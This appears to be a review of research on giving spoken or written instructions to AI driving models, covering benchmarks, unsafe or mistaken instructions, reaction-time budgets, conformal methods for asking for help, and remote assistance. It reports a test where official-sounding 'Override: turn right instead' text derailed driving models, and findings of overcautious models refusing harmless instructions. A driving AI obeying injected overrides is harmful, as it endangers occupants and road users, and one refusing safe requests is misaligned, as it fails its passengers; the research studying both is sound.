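Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues ran an open-loop test on real street scenes from the *doScenes* dataset. They gave the dataset's instructions to OpenEMMA, a driving model built on a general vision-language model, and compared the model's trajectories with the recorded ones in 849 scenes. Adding an instruction reduced the average error by 98.7 per cent. Almost all of this reduction came from a few scenes in which the model without instructions had placed the car so far away that its average error was more than 6 kilometres. In many of these scenes the car should have stood still, and an instruction to wait for the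 light or for a pedestrian prevented the mistake.

The benefit largely disappears when the roughly 20 worst scenes are excluded. The average error was then 2.88 metres with no instruction and 2.93 metres with one. Many scenes had several instructions from different annotators, and counting only the instruction that worked best in each scene lowers the error to 2.73 metres. This 5 per cent gain may be partly luck, because the best of several attempts tends to beat a single attempt even if the words have no effect. Instructions of up to four words made the predictions worse, raising the error from 3.00 to 3.32 metres. This is a bad sign for sudden events, when a passenger may have time for only a few words.

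Teams have since competed on this dataset in the doScenes Instructed Driving Challenge, in which a model receives camera images, the car's past motion and an instruction, and predicts the car's path over the next six seconds. The organisers' baseline that used only past motion had an average error of 7.11 metres, and their baseline with instructions did slightly worse, at 7.20. Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe the winning entry, which reduced the error to 2.09 metres, in *A DVDrive Approach for doScenes Instructed Driving Challenge*. Their model learned from the instructions, but it also used cameras all round the car and an improved method of locating things in the images. They do not report its error without the instructions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the words.

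The challenge does not include opposite instructions either, so a model can score well by predicting the recorded drive from the images and past motion alone. The instructions seldom mention speed or driving style, and *doScenes* warns that models trained on them may not respond to such requests. This could include requests to slow down near roadworks.

### When the first choice is blocked

Some of Language2Drive's hardest tasks are the most similar to the fallen-tree example. They use instructions such as "If E101 is occupied, park in E102; otherwise use E101", where the codes are parking spaces, and the opposite instruction names a different fallback. "If the street is blocked, take Division Street" has the same structure. The car has to detect that its first choice is unavailable, store the alternative the person named and go there. Parking in some other free space isn't enough, just as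 some other detour wouldn't suit a passenger who had a reason to prefer Division Street.

None of the six models completed any of these conditional instructions in 180 runs. They also failed every time they had to visit places in a given order, or go somewhere and then return to a place they had been told to remember. These three kinds of task account for 504 runs without a strict success. The only multi-step instructions any model carried out were those to maintain a condition until a certain event happened, which succeeded in seven of 72 runs.

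The models' failures on the conditional tasks may have causes other than the word "if". All these tasks take place in the underground car park and end with precise parking. With the instruction about E101, Alpamayo 1.5 drove 124 metres in one run and 165 in the other without completing either. It also failed to park in the right space in both runs of a simpler pair, which only asked for B204 or B205, despite driving more than 160 metres each time. On one of the return trips, it hit a fixed object after 16 seconds and spent most of the run stuck. To isolate the effect of the condition, the researchers would need tasks whose steps the models can already manage.

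The conditional tasks also differ from a road closing during a drive, because the space is occupied from the start and the passenger has foreseen the problem and said in advance what to do. In a real correction, the car may already be following a plan when the obstacle appears, and the new instruction has to replace part of that plan. You et al. separately tested the models on 24 CARLA routes with events such as blocked junctions, roadworks and parked obstacles, but no passenger gave instructions on those routes.

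## What happens when an instruction is wrong, unclear or unsafe?

Suppose a car stops because its software classifies a heap of wet leaves as a fallen tree, and the passenger says, "It's only leaves, drive on." The instruction is useful only if it can override the software's classification. But if the leaves hide a trunk, a car that follows the instruction will hit it. A car that never lets instructions override its sensors will avoid the trunk, but it will also stay stuck when there are only leaves.

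### Changing the words while the images stay fixed

*GridDriver* measured how far words can shift a planned path away from what the cameras show. The planner can first write a sentence explaining the scene, then use it with the images to plan a path for the next three seconds. Using recorded frames from nuScenes, the researchers changed the sentence but not the images. For comparison, they ran the planner on the same frames with either no sentence or a neutral one of the same length. They tested two versions of the planner, one of which also received the car's current motion as a separate input. The table shows the average change in the length of the planned path, in metres.

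| Inserted sentence | Frames | With motion input | Without motion input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian warning, pedestrian present | 578 | −0.46 | −0.78 |
| Pedestrian warning, no pedestrian | 2,113 | −0.49 | −0.74 |
| Stopped-car warning | 2,691 | −0.56 | −0.84 |
| "Road ahead is free", road free | 493 | +0.64 | +0.39 |
| "Road ahead is free", road blocked | 386 | +0.55 | +0.21 |
| Generic sentence, car stopped | 879 | +0.96 | +1.10 |

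A pedestrian warning shortened the path by almost the same amount whether or not a pedestrian was there. The all-clear lengthened it even when the road was blocked, though by less than when the road was free. When the car was standing still, a generic sentence had a larger effect than the all-clear. The researchers suspect that the model associates any explanation with starting to move, because such sentences often follow a cue to proceed. Some of the all-clear's effect may therefore not depend on its meaning.

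The changes are small. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 42 metres in three seconds, so a path half a metre shorter would do little to protect a real pedestrian. The test was also open-loop, whereas a moving car replans several times a second. The effect of a false all-clear could build up from one plan to the next or disappear as the obstacle came closer, and this experiment can't show which.

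The inserted sentences also replaced the model's own explanation, not a passenger's remark. Zhang and colleagues found that SimLingo responded very differently to its own comments and to explicit instructions, so the figures may not apply to instructions from passengers.

Changing the navigation instruction more closely resembles a passenger's mistake. When the researchers reversed the direction of a turn in 1,003 frames, the path shifted by 0.52 to 0.65 metres towards the newly requested side. When they requested a turn in 1,367 frames with no junction, it shifted by only 0.12 to 0.13 metres. The road layout seems to reduce the response to an impossible request but not eliminate it.

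### Misheard, vague and mistaken instructions

Most bad instructions will probably come from well-meaning people, and some will result from speech recognition errors. Software could reject obvious nonsense, such as the "Lakota cabsi" in Ma and colleagues' uncorrected transcripts. Mishearing "left" as "right" is more dangerous because the resulting instruction still makes sense. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision and Language* that the passenger may not know such an error has changed the request.

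People also change their minds mid-sentence. *DRIVE* gives the example "Turn left—no, wait, I mean right." An agent that acts on the first two words starts the wrong turn, but waiting for the speaker to finish delays its response to every instruction, including the clear ones. Such slips are common. According to the same paper, annotators marked 5.9 per cent of the tokens in Switchboard, a widely used collection of recorded conversations, as disfluent.

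Other instructions depend on gestures or glances that a microphone can't pick up. A passenger who says "over there" is probably pointing or looking at something. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues have some evidence that naming something in the scene matters. With the worst outliers removed, instructions that named nothing in the scene, such as "Go straight", raised their model's average error from 3.01 to 3.40 metres. Those that named only a moving object, such as "Follow the yellow car", lowered it from 2.83 to 2.76 metres. Length may explain some of this difference, because instructions that name nothing are probably shorter, and very short instructions also did badly.

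Greer and colleagues compare the effects of different wordings in the same experiment. Where several annotators had written instructions for one drive, the least helpful wording gave an average error of 3.11 metres, compared with 2.88 metres for no instruction. Picking the worst of several attempts exaggerates the harm, but all the annotators were describing a drive that had gone well.

Better speech recognition won't help when the speaker is wrong. A headrest may hide a cyclist on the left from a passenger in the back seat, while the car's side camera has a clear view. The agent could then understand "go left, it's clear" perfectly and still be misled. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their model has an "always-act" bias, meaning it produces a trajectory for every instruction, including ones that nobody should carry out.

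### Obeying safe instructions and resisting unsafe ones

Most instructions are dangerous only in some situations. Shao and colleagues added misleading instructions to LMDrive's training data, such as "Change to left lane" on a single-lane road, though the same instruction would be ordinary on a motorway. SimLingo's developers trained it with a switch that sets whether it follows every instruction or rejects those that would cause a collision.

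Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDriveVLA*, tested whether that switch works in closed loop. They point out that a model that ignores every instruction looks safe when tested only on bad ones, and a model that obeys every instruction looks good when tested only on sensible ones, so they ran both kinds of test in CARLA. For the sensible instructions, they removed all traffic and turned every light green on 210 routes, so the car had no reason to hold back. On another 150 routes, they gave the car an instruction that was unsafe in that situation just as a dangerous event began.

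The paper's own model, SafeDriveVLA, labels each instruction as one to carry out, follow with caution, or override before it plans. A second network predicts how the scene would look over the next 2.5 seconds if the car followed the instruction exactly. The table includes versions of the model without these parts.

| Model | Safe instructions carried out (%) | Collisions after unsafe instructions | Traffic violations after unsafe instructions |
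|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, no switch set | 52.4 | 66 | 60 |
| SimLingo, set to follow instructions | 55.6 | 166 | 57 |
| SimLingo, set to safety | 55.6 | 60 | 61 |
| SafeDriveVLA without labels or prediction | 55.1 | 46 | 47 |
| SafeDriveVLA with labels only | 59.8 | 40 | 10 |
| SafeDriveVLA, complete | 83.0 | 38 | 9 |

Setting SimLingo to follow instructions led to about two and a half times as many collisions, and it followed instructions only slightly better. The safety setting eliminated the extra collisions but was hardly better than using no setting. Some of SimLingo's remaining failures may have little to do with unsafe requests, because the instruction was its only guide to the route, and it drove poorly from instructions alone even with no traffic.

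The labels made SafeDriveVLA much safer but only slightly more obedient. Adding the prediction raised obedience from 60 to 83 per cent with almost no loss of safety. Xie and colleagues explain that a model that can't predict the result of an instruction is overcautious even with harmless instructions. This suggests that some of the conflict between obedience and safety comes from poor prediction, which is encouraging for language corrections.

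In one example, SafeDriveVLA was told to "stay in your lane and keep speed at 8 m/s ignoring other factors". It complied until something blocked the lane, then braked to 3.4 metres a second, steered round the obstacle and sped up again. But it was generally bad at keeping to requested speeds, with an average error of 4.28 metres a second (about 15 kilometres an hour), against 1.3 to 1.7 metres a second for SimLingo. The prediction step predicts the same movement for every speed request, so it cannot show whether driving at that speed would be safe. The developers also wrote the tests themselves and drew the instructions from fixed lists of paraphrases.

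### Refusing and doing something useful instead

Language2Drive (You et al.) includes six unsafe requests. Two asked the car to park in an occupied space. The other four asked it to overtake unsafely, follow less than a second behind another vehicle, drive at 50 kilometres an hour or more despite a speed restriction, or cut in dangerously. Two of the six required a refusal, two a safe fallback, and two a limited version of the request that the car could carry out safely.

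Six models attempted each case once. Three of the 36 runs met all the conditions, and all three were refusals, two by LMDrive and one by Qwen-Drive. None of the 24 runs that called for a fallback or a limited alternative succeeded. In most runs, the cars neither took the forbidden action nor met the benchmark's safety conditions. They took the forbidden action in three runs and met the safety conditions in seven.

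Even the refusals are hard to interpret, because a car that barely moves would also appear to refuse a dangerous overtake. On separate routes with no passenger instructions, Qwen-Drive made almost no progress, scoring 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards covering the route promptly. The six cases include no matching harmless requests, such as overtaking with plenty of room, which would be needed to rule out this explanation. The models also had no way to tell the passenger why they had refused.

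A short delay may be a useful alternative. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) describes a passenger asking to move left while a car approaches in that lane at 18 metres a second. One simulated agent moved over at once and crashed 0.95 seconds later. Another waited 1.5 seconds for the car to pass and then changed lane.

### Reading the instruction back, or asking about it

A car can catch many misunderstandings by reading the instruction back before it acts. If it says "Turning right at the next junction", a passenger who said "left" has a chance to object. "Stopping behind the white van" also shows which van the car has picked. But this exchange may take several seconds, which a moving car may not have. Constant confirmation would also become tiresome, so a designer might use it only for instructions that are hard to undo. Reading the instruction back also doesn't correct false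 beliefs, because a passenger who wrongly thinks the left side is clear will still confirm "left".

The car has to describe what it is going to do, which is harder than repeating the instruction. In one Language2Drive run, Alpamayo 1.5 was told to keep its lane and described a lane change, but the car stayed in its lane. A passenger who heard that description would have corrected a car that was already doing the right thing. Generating the description from the planned trajectory would be safer.

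Restating a passenger's instruction can help even if the restatement isn't spoken aloud. Qu and colleagues' agent, Jev-AD, converts each request into a standard form, such as "assertive: drive somewhat faster than traffic", and passes this on with the original words. In a test on ten scenes, the agent achieved what the passenger wanted in 90 per cent of trials with this step and 65 per cent without it.

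Asking a question makes more sense when the software has a specific doubt. Jev-AD estimates the probability that a request explicitly asks for a collision, harm to people or a traffic offence. It refuses the request at 0.8 or above and holds it for clarification between 0.2 and 0.8. Below 0.2, it carries out the request if it concerns driving. Among 138 commands written for the study, it blocked all 23 unsafe requests and none of the 105 safe ones. It held about three in ten borderline requests, including "Stay glued to the bumper of the car ahead so nobody cuts in".

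No one answered questions in the simulation, which treated a held command as a refusal, so the study doesn't show whether asking would have settled the matter. The thresholds also apply only to the wording. "Pull over there" would pass because it doesn't ask for harm, even though the car can't identify the place. The car would interrupt constantly if it asked about every such phrase, but it would have to guess if it asked too seldom. How often it should ask probably depends on whether it is moving.

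### Checking the trajectory

An independent check tests the car's planned movement, regardless of how persuasive the passenger's instruction was. Ordinary code uses the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles to predict where they will be, and flags the movement if it would bring the car too close to them.

Jev-AD checks whether each action the car could take is safe. Every half second, the agent chooses among at most five actions, such as changing lane or slowing down. For each action, a small trained network predicts how nearby vehicles will move over the next two seconds, and code works out whether the car would crash or come within 1.5 seconds of a crash. The decision model is instructed to avoid dangerous actions when a safe one exists, but nothing enforces this instruction.

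In simulated motorway merging, these warnings cut the share of runs with a collision from 26.0 to 2.4 per cent. In recorded traffic replayed in a simulator, the share fell from 48.2 to 2.8 per cent. A cruder check, which assumes that other vehicles keep their current speed and direction, did about as well, with collisions in 2.8 per cent of merging runs and 1.8 per cent of replayed runs, so most of the benefit evidently comes from having any check. Only one of the 12 remaining collisions in the merging test followed a choice that broke the rule, so making the check compulsory would have changed little there.

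The main drawback is false alarms. In recorded traffic, the trained network wrongly flagged 10 per cent of safe actions and the crude check 17 per cent, and each missed about 7 per cent of the dangerous ones. False alarms can block the request a worried passenger is most likely to make, which is to stop. When passengers made this request in the merging test, the crude check flagged slowing down as a rear-end danger in 36 per cent of decisions, because its calculation assumed that the car behind would not brake. With the crude check, the car stopped in 90 of 100 cases, compared with all 100 with the trained network. On a roundabout, it took 8.3 seconds to stop instead of 2.2.

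A collision check can also be wrong when the car misperceives the road. Qu and colleagues gave their agent exact positions from the simulator, so it never mistook leaves for a tree. If a car on a real road made this mistake and its passenger told it to drive through the leaves, the check would reject the planned path even though the passenger was right.

One compromise is to treat warnings and reassurances differently. The car could slow down at once on hearing "watch out", but act on "it's clear" only after confirming it with its sensors, a closer look at low speed or a second person. This is probably sensible, since an unnecessary slowdown usually does less harm than a collision. However, Greer and colleagues warn that a planner that gives too much weight to words like "stop" and "wait" may brake needlessly and risk being hit from behind, or freeze at a junction and confuse other drivers.

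They did not measure this effect of instructions, but another experiment in their paper shows how easily a sensitive alarm goes off. It used CLIP to compare camera images with phrases describing hazards. The most sensitive setting detected 99 per cent of clips that contained a hazard, but gave at least one false alarm in 66 per cent of ordinary clips. Requiring two phrases to agree reduced that to 30 per cent of ordinary clips, while still detecting 92 per cent of the hazardous ones.

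### Whose instruction prevails

None of these remedies settles what the car should do when two people give conflicting instructions that are both safe. The car then needs some way to rank the speakers. Hamid and colleagues tested a similar problem, using instructions such as "Override: turn right instead", which sound official and contradict the planned route. On short routes, the share of the route completed fell from 75 to 46 per cent for LMDrive and from 81 to 43 per cent for BEVDriver. The models received only text, which didn't indicate who was speaking or whether that person had any right to override the route. The researchers didn't test the same contradictions in plainer language, so the official tone may have made no difference.

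Whose instruction the car follows should depend on what the instruction is about. Passengers normally choose the destination, and an officer who closes a street has no reason to change it. The officer's order should rule out the street but leave the destination alone, and a remote assistant could then suggest another route. This keeps more of what each person wants than a single ranking with the police at the top and the passenger at the bottom, but the software has to work out whether a sentence concerns the goal, the path or the trajectory.

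The car also has to identify who is speaking. A microphone inside the car can probably separate the passenger from someone in the street, but a uniform or a confident voice is weak proof of authority. Anyone who can send speech or text to the driving agent might deliberately give it harmful instructions. Stricter identity checks would reduce that risk, but they would delay a real officer or a road worker who has run over to help.

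Someone with authority to direct the car can still be wrong about the facts. If an officer waves the car forward and a passenger shouts that a child has run in front of it, the car should brake, even if the passenger has less authority. The software can establish who gave an order before following it, but it may have to act on a warning of immediate danger before it knows who is speaking, even though that means responding to some false alarms.

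## Is there time for a person to help, and how does the car know when to ask?

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres a second) and braking firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, stops in about 16 metres (v²/2a = 13.9²/12). Software that takes half a second to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes adds 7 metres, for a total of 23. With DriVLMe's delay of about 5 seconds per decision, the car would travel 69 metres before it began to brake.

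### From the obstacle to the brakes

A spoken correction adds the time a person needs to notice the obstacle, understand it and speak. The closest measurements come from research on drivers taking over from automation. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of the time between an alert or hazard and the driver's first action, such as braking or steering. The average was 2.72 seconds. This is a rough estimate of the delay before a passenger starts to speak, since a passenger doesn't have to reach for the wheel but does have to find the words.

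"Go round it on the left" takes about two seconds to say. In the laptop test of Talk2Drive's code, three of the language models averaged 1.8 to 3.7 seconds to turn speech into a command. The table adds these times together for a car that keeps its speed until it receives a command to stop.

| Step | Time (seconds) | Distance at 50 km/h (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger notices the obstacle and decides what to say | 2.7 | 38 |
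| Passenger speaks | 2.0 | 28 |
| Software transcribes the words and outputs a command | 1.8–3.7 | 25–51 |
| Car brakes to a stop | 2.3 | 16 |
| Total | 8.8–10.7 | 107–133 |

The total is roughly five times the distance the car needs on its own. It would be longer for many passengers, because it is based on an average, and the mean times in the studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a phone or similar device added 1.33 seconds, which is 18 metres at this speed. People were about a second faster the second time they had to take over, but a passenger will usually be facing a particular blockage for the first time.

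People respond faster in an emergency, taking an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. However, nearly all the studies used driving simulators, and the participants were drivers, who expect to control a car. A passenger who is reading or asleep would probably take longer. According to two earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver to take over, and 10 seconds is adequate. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 97 metres in 7 seconds and 139 metres in 10 seconds.

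An alert shortens the delay, though estimates of the benefit differ widely. Zhang and colleagues found an average saving of 0.58 seconds, while *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, puts the reduction at 64.7 per cent. Sound works better than a visual signal alone, so a car that speaks first could save some time. But the car can only warn the passenger about an obstacle it has already detected, and by then it can also start braking.

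### Helpers who are somewhere else

A remote assistant has more steps. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said the operator receives and confirms a notification, connects to the car and assesses the situation. In remote assistance, the operator then confirms a trajectory and watches the car carry it out. All this assumes an operator is free when the request arrives.

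The video link causes further delay. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) points out that operators see the road late and that their commands take time to reach the car and move its controls. It also cites evidence that people who rely on video are worse at judging where objects are and what they are.

In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks. Each car approached at about 120 kilometres an hour with 200 metres of its path already planned, or 6 seconds of driving. The participants had two minutes to get every car through, and a car that ran out of path stopped and waited. They did best, and were happiest, when they chose from paths the software offered. Drawing a path by hand worked worst. The participants used a mouse, not speech, and the simulation had no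 transmission delay, so real assistants would be slower.

The paper also cites research which concluded that it would be unsafe to make a remote operator take control of a fast-moving car within seconds, and that remote driving is safe only below 10 miles an hour or after the car has pulled over. Colley and colleagues argue that the limits are looser for remote assistance, because the car still handles speed, braking and collision avoidance. This is reasonable, but the car must be able to manage safely until the advice arrives.

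### Close obstacles, stopped cars and cases in between

A question is useful before the car stops only if the answer can arrive while there is still room to brake. If d is the distance to the obstacle, the requirement is

d > v(t_q + t_p + t_c) + v²/2a

where v is the car's speed, a is its braking rate, t_q is the time the car takes to ask, t_p is the time the person takes to think and reply, and t_c is the computing time. The tree that falls 40 metres ahead fails this test even if the car asks nothing and computes instantly, because the person's 4.7 seconds alone use up 66 metres at 50 kilometres an hour. Once it has stopped, v is zero and the calculation no longer limits the conversation, although the car may be blocking other traffic or standing somewhere dangerous.

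A lane closure that the car detects from far away falls between these extremes. Suppose the car is 200 metres from the closure, the minimum range that Colley and colleagues cite for laser scanners. At 50 kilometres an hour, it has 13.2 seconds before it must brake. A three-second question, a reply and the processing take 9.5 to 11.4 seconds, which leaves about 2 to 4 seconds. If the car slows gently to 30 kilometres an hour as soon as it detects the closure, it has about 22 seconds before it must brake. Slowing early is therefore useful even before the car has determined what to ask.

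At 120 kilometres an hour, the same 200 metres leaves only 3.2 seconds, because the car covers more ground each second and needs 93 metres to brake. Better sensors could give the person more time. Colley and colleagues quote a claim by Waymo that its cars can identify stop signs more than 500 metres away, which would leave about 12 seconds at this speed. But at that distance, it is probably harder to tell which lane a row of cones closes than to identify a stop sign, and the passenger may not be able to see the cones at all.

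Even when there is enough time, the passenger may not answer, so the car needs a safe default, such as slowing down and merging when there is a gap. The planner-scheduling system similarly kept driving safely while it waited for a late script.

### Faster computers and the human part of the delay

Computing delay has fallen sharply since DriVLMe. *GridDriver* uses a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, about a quarter the size of DriVLMe's. On one graphics processor, it turns camera images into a planned trajectory in 32.7 milliseconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour moves less than half a metre in that time. On a research vehicle with two processors, the complete system produced 9.4 plans a second, or one every metre and a half at that speed. Much of the remaining time went to moving, preparing and synchronising the sensor data.

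*GridDriver* achieves this partly by separating driving from talking. The model produces the trajectory and the first piece of an explanation together, then adds the rest of the sentence in the gaps between later plans. A full sentence takes 153 milliseconds on average, but the next trajectory doesn't have to wait for it. These figures don't include a passenger's speech, because the instructions came from navigation software as text. The system displayed its plans but never steered the vehicle, so the test shows that it computes fast enough but not whether it would drive safely.

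The planner's range limits the time a person has to help more than the planner's speed does. It represents only the road within 51.2 metres in each direction, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 3.7 seconds. A passenger who reacted to something at the edge of this area would still be speaking when the car reached it.

Even if the model computed instantly, the total in the table would still be 82 metres, because the passenger has to notice, decide and speak, and the car has to brake. At this speed, cutting the delay from 5 seconds to 33 milliseconds saves 69 metres, but removing the last 33 milliseconds would save only half a metre.

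Passengers can also take in only so much information from the car. GridDriver's developers found that frequent explanations and too many icons overwhelmed the passenger. They kept each written sentence on the screen for at least two seconds, many times longer than the model took to generate it. A designer can save more time by having the car warn the passenger earlier or ask a question that needs only a one-word answer than by speeding up the model.

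### Asking when stuck or uncertain

DriVLMe never asked for help. The simplest remedy is a timer that makes the car ask when it has stood still for too long without a known reason, such as a red light. The car then doesn't need to estimate its own uncertainty. But a short limit would make it ask whenever a delivery van stopped in front of it, and a long one would hold up the traffic behind. The timer also doesn't help when a moving car is confidently making a mistake. Some cars can ask earlier because their limits are known in advance. In *ROADS*, cars requested help as they approached roadworks that they couldn't handle alone or weren't allowed to.

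The software can also estimate how likely it is to be wrong. *UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025) does this for every object a car detects. The uncertainty score is 1 − p, where p is the car's confidence in its identification, corrected to match how often such identifications turn out to be right. The car exchanges short text messages with nearby cars heading towards the same place, and uses the messages that most reduce its uncertainty. In one simulated example, a car joining a motorway learns from another car about a vehicle relevant to its merge.

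Asking other cars avoids the wait for a person to answer. At the fallen tree, a car on the far side could report a broken power line that the passenger can't see. The passenger would still have to be asked whether they want to go on to the friend's house, so other cars could replace only some of the questions.

A model's uncorrected confidence is a poor guide to when it needs help. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose models on camera images from a simulator. Each image had a planned trajectory drawn on top, which the models had to classify as safe or unsafe. One model flagged 4.6 per cent of the trajectories that led to a collision within 2.5 seconds, and the other flagged 39.1 per cent. A car that asked for help only when one of these models flagged a trajectory would have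 failed to ask before most of the collisions.

### Asking when more than one option remains

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of plausible answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system for household and tabletop robots. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. If only one option is plausible enough, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

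To decide which options are plausible enough, the researchers collect N example situations and label the correct option in each. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate ε. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold q is the score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

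Suppose a developer has 19 examples of blocked roads and accepts an error rate of 10 per cent. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th-lowest score. If that score is 0.70, the car keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30. At the fallen tree, the model might give these probabilities:

| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 0.48 | Yes |
| Turn back and take Division Street | 0.35 | Yes |
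| Wait | 0.12 | No |
| Pass on the right | 0.03 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | No |

Two options remain, so the car asks, "Shall I pass on the left or take Division Street?" If a parked van also blocked the left side and Division Street had a probability of 0.81, the car would turn back without asking. With an error rate of 5 per cent, q would be the highest of the 19 scores. If that score were 0.90, the car would keep every option with a probability above 0.10, which would include waiting. A stricter guarantee makes the car ask more often and offer more choices.

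The set is guaranteed to contain the correct option in at least 1 − ε of new situations, averaged over all of them. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a bad model produces larger sets and more questions. With few examples, the actual rate can vary a lot from one set of examples to another. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and adjusted the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99 per cent of such sets of examples.

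In one test, a real robot arm had to sort toy food according to preferences that were only partly specified. KnowNo came close to the target of 75 per cent success, achieving 74 per cent, but it asked for help in 58 per cent of steps. Without help, the same robot succeeded in 38 per cent of trials. Few passengers would want a car that needed advice on more than half of its decisions.

In *SafePath*, Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea (2025) adapted the idea to driving. When they applied KnowNo to paths in nuScenes, it asked for human help every time, because several paths always remained. Their own system asks only if the remaining paths differ substantially; otherwise, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk of collision. At a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, it handed over between 0 and 35 per cent of decisions, depending on how similar the paths had to be for it to choose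 by itself.

This is sensible, since a passenger shouldn't have to choose between two lines through the same gap. But Doula and colleagues measure similarity by comparing written descriptions of the paths, and "pass on the left" may look very similar to "pass on the right". Their guarantee is also weaker than they suggest. Even if the set contains at least one safe path, the system could pick an unsafe one, unless all the paths that count as similar are equally safe. They ran their collision tests with no handovers, so the results don't show whether asking a person made the car safer.

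### When the road differs from the examples

The guarantee depends on the new situation resembling the calibration examples. In the fallen-tree calculation, if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 20, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 18. If the examples all show roadworks in daylight and the car meets a fallen tree at night, that 90 per cent chance is no longer guaranteed. The model may give the correct option a much lower probability than it did in the examples, and the car may then discard that option. If only one option remains and it is wrong, the car acts on it without asking.

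Marques and colleagues calibrated their monitor to catch 90 per cent of unsafe trajectories. In tests on unseen scenarios, it caught only 77.5 or 80.5 per cent, depending on the model, when it used one threshold for every scene. All the scenarios involved sudden braking, pedestrians on the road or a wall across it, so a completely new kind of event might lower the rate further.

Giving more weight to calibration examples that resembled the current scene raised the rate to between 88.4 and 89.6 per cent. But the improved monitor also gave false alarms for 44.5 to 51.8 per cent of safe trajectories. That is too many to put to a passenger, so the alarms would be more useful as a signal for the car to slow down and check again, and to ask the passenger only if the doubt remains.

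KnowNo also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly and that the person answers faithfully. Both assumptions are harder to meet on the road. If either fails, the car can hit someone even when its set of options is perfectly calibrated.

### Letting the software solve the problem

*LeAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) consults a language model instead of a person. A fast neural network normally drives the car. If it can't get past a problem, the safety software stops the car, and after a set waiting time the system calls GPT-4o-mini. The model receives a written description of the lanes, signals and nearby objects, assesses where the objects may move, and chooses from a fixed list of actions such as changing lane or holding position. The safety software then carries out the choice at low speed. It allows smaller margins than usual so that the car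 can squeeze past an obstacle, but still enforces basic collision avoidance.

On 26 simulated routes in CARLA, LeAD scored 71.96 out of 100 and completed 93.43 per cent of the route distance. The best of the four comparison systems scored 61.57. Tests on three sets of longer routes are a better measure of the language model's contribution because they compare the same car with and without it. In the last column, a lower figure means more offences or collisions.

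| Town | Driving score, without → with | Route completed (%), without → with | Penalty factor, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town01 | 19.7 → 25.4 | 51.3 → 64.6 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| Town02 | 44.5 → 55.5 | 51.3 → 79.0 | 0.88 → 0.65 |
| Town04 | 71.3 → 74.5 | 85.5 → 88.7 | 0.84 → 0.84 |

The language model helped the car get further in every town. In Town02, where progress improved most, the car also got more penalties, perhaps partly because it drove further. The benefit was smallest in Town04, which had the hardest routes by the paper's ranking, although the paper states that the benefit grew with the difficulty of the routes. The model sometimes kept choosing "Hold", which left the car stuck.

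LeAD suits obstacles that the car only needs to find a way past. It needs no passenger and doesn't wait for a person to answer. But the language model's information about the scene comes from the car's perception software, including any mistakes, which a passenger looking out of the window might notice. The simulated tests also used fixed destinations and prohibited human intervention, so they could not compare the model's advice with a person's.

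The two approaches could work together. After stopping at the tree, the car could use its language model to look for a safe way past, and ask the passenger only if the model keeps choosing "Hold" or if the remaining options lead to different places. The passenger would then avoid most questions about steering but still choose between Division Street and going home.

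## What do human helpers and spoken commands do on public roads today?

A driverless car that needs advice on a public road usually gets it from a company employee, who may be in another country. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this remote assistance works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. An Aurora truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. The other companies also wrote that their vehicles can reject bad advice, but what an assistant can do differs by company.

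### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that the car's software sends a request to a human assistant when a situation is ambiguous. If roadworkers have set out cones in an unusual pattern, for example, the request might be about which lane the cones close. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.

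The assistant can answer the question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. The car keeps driving or waiting under its own control and decides whether and when to follow the advice. Waymo's letter to the senator describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up, and the assistant proposed that it rejoin the road.

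When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends a human assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blockage. The car checks its surroundings again before it moves.

Tesla gives its operators the most power. They can change the car's path or destination, and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it themselves at up to 16 kilometres an hour. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, also includes transmission delay figures that some companies supplied later.

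| Company | What the assistant can do | Remote driving | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, mark closed lanes, request a lane, propose a path | No, but a tool can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
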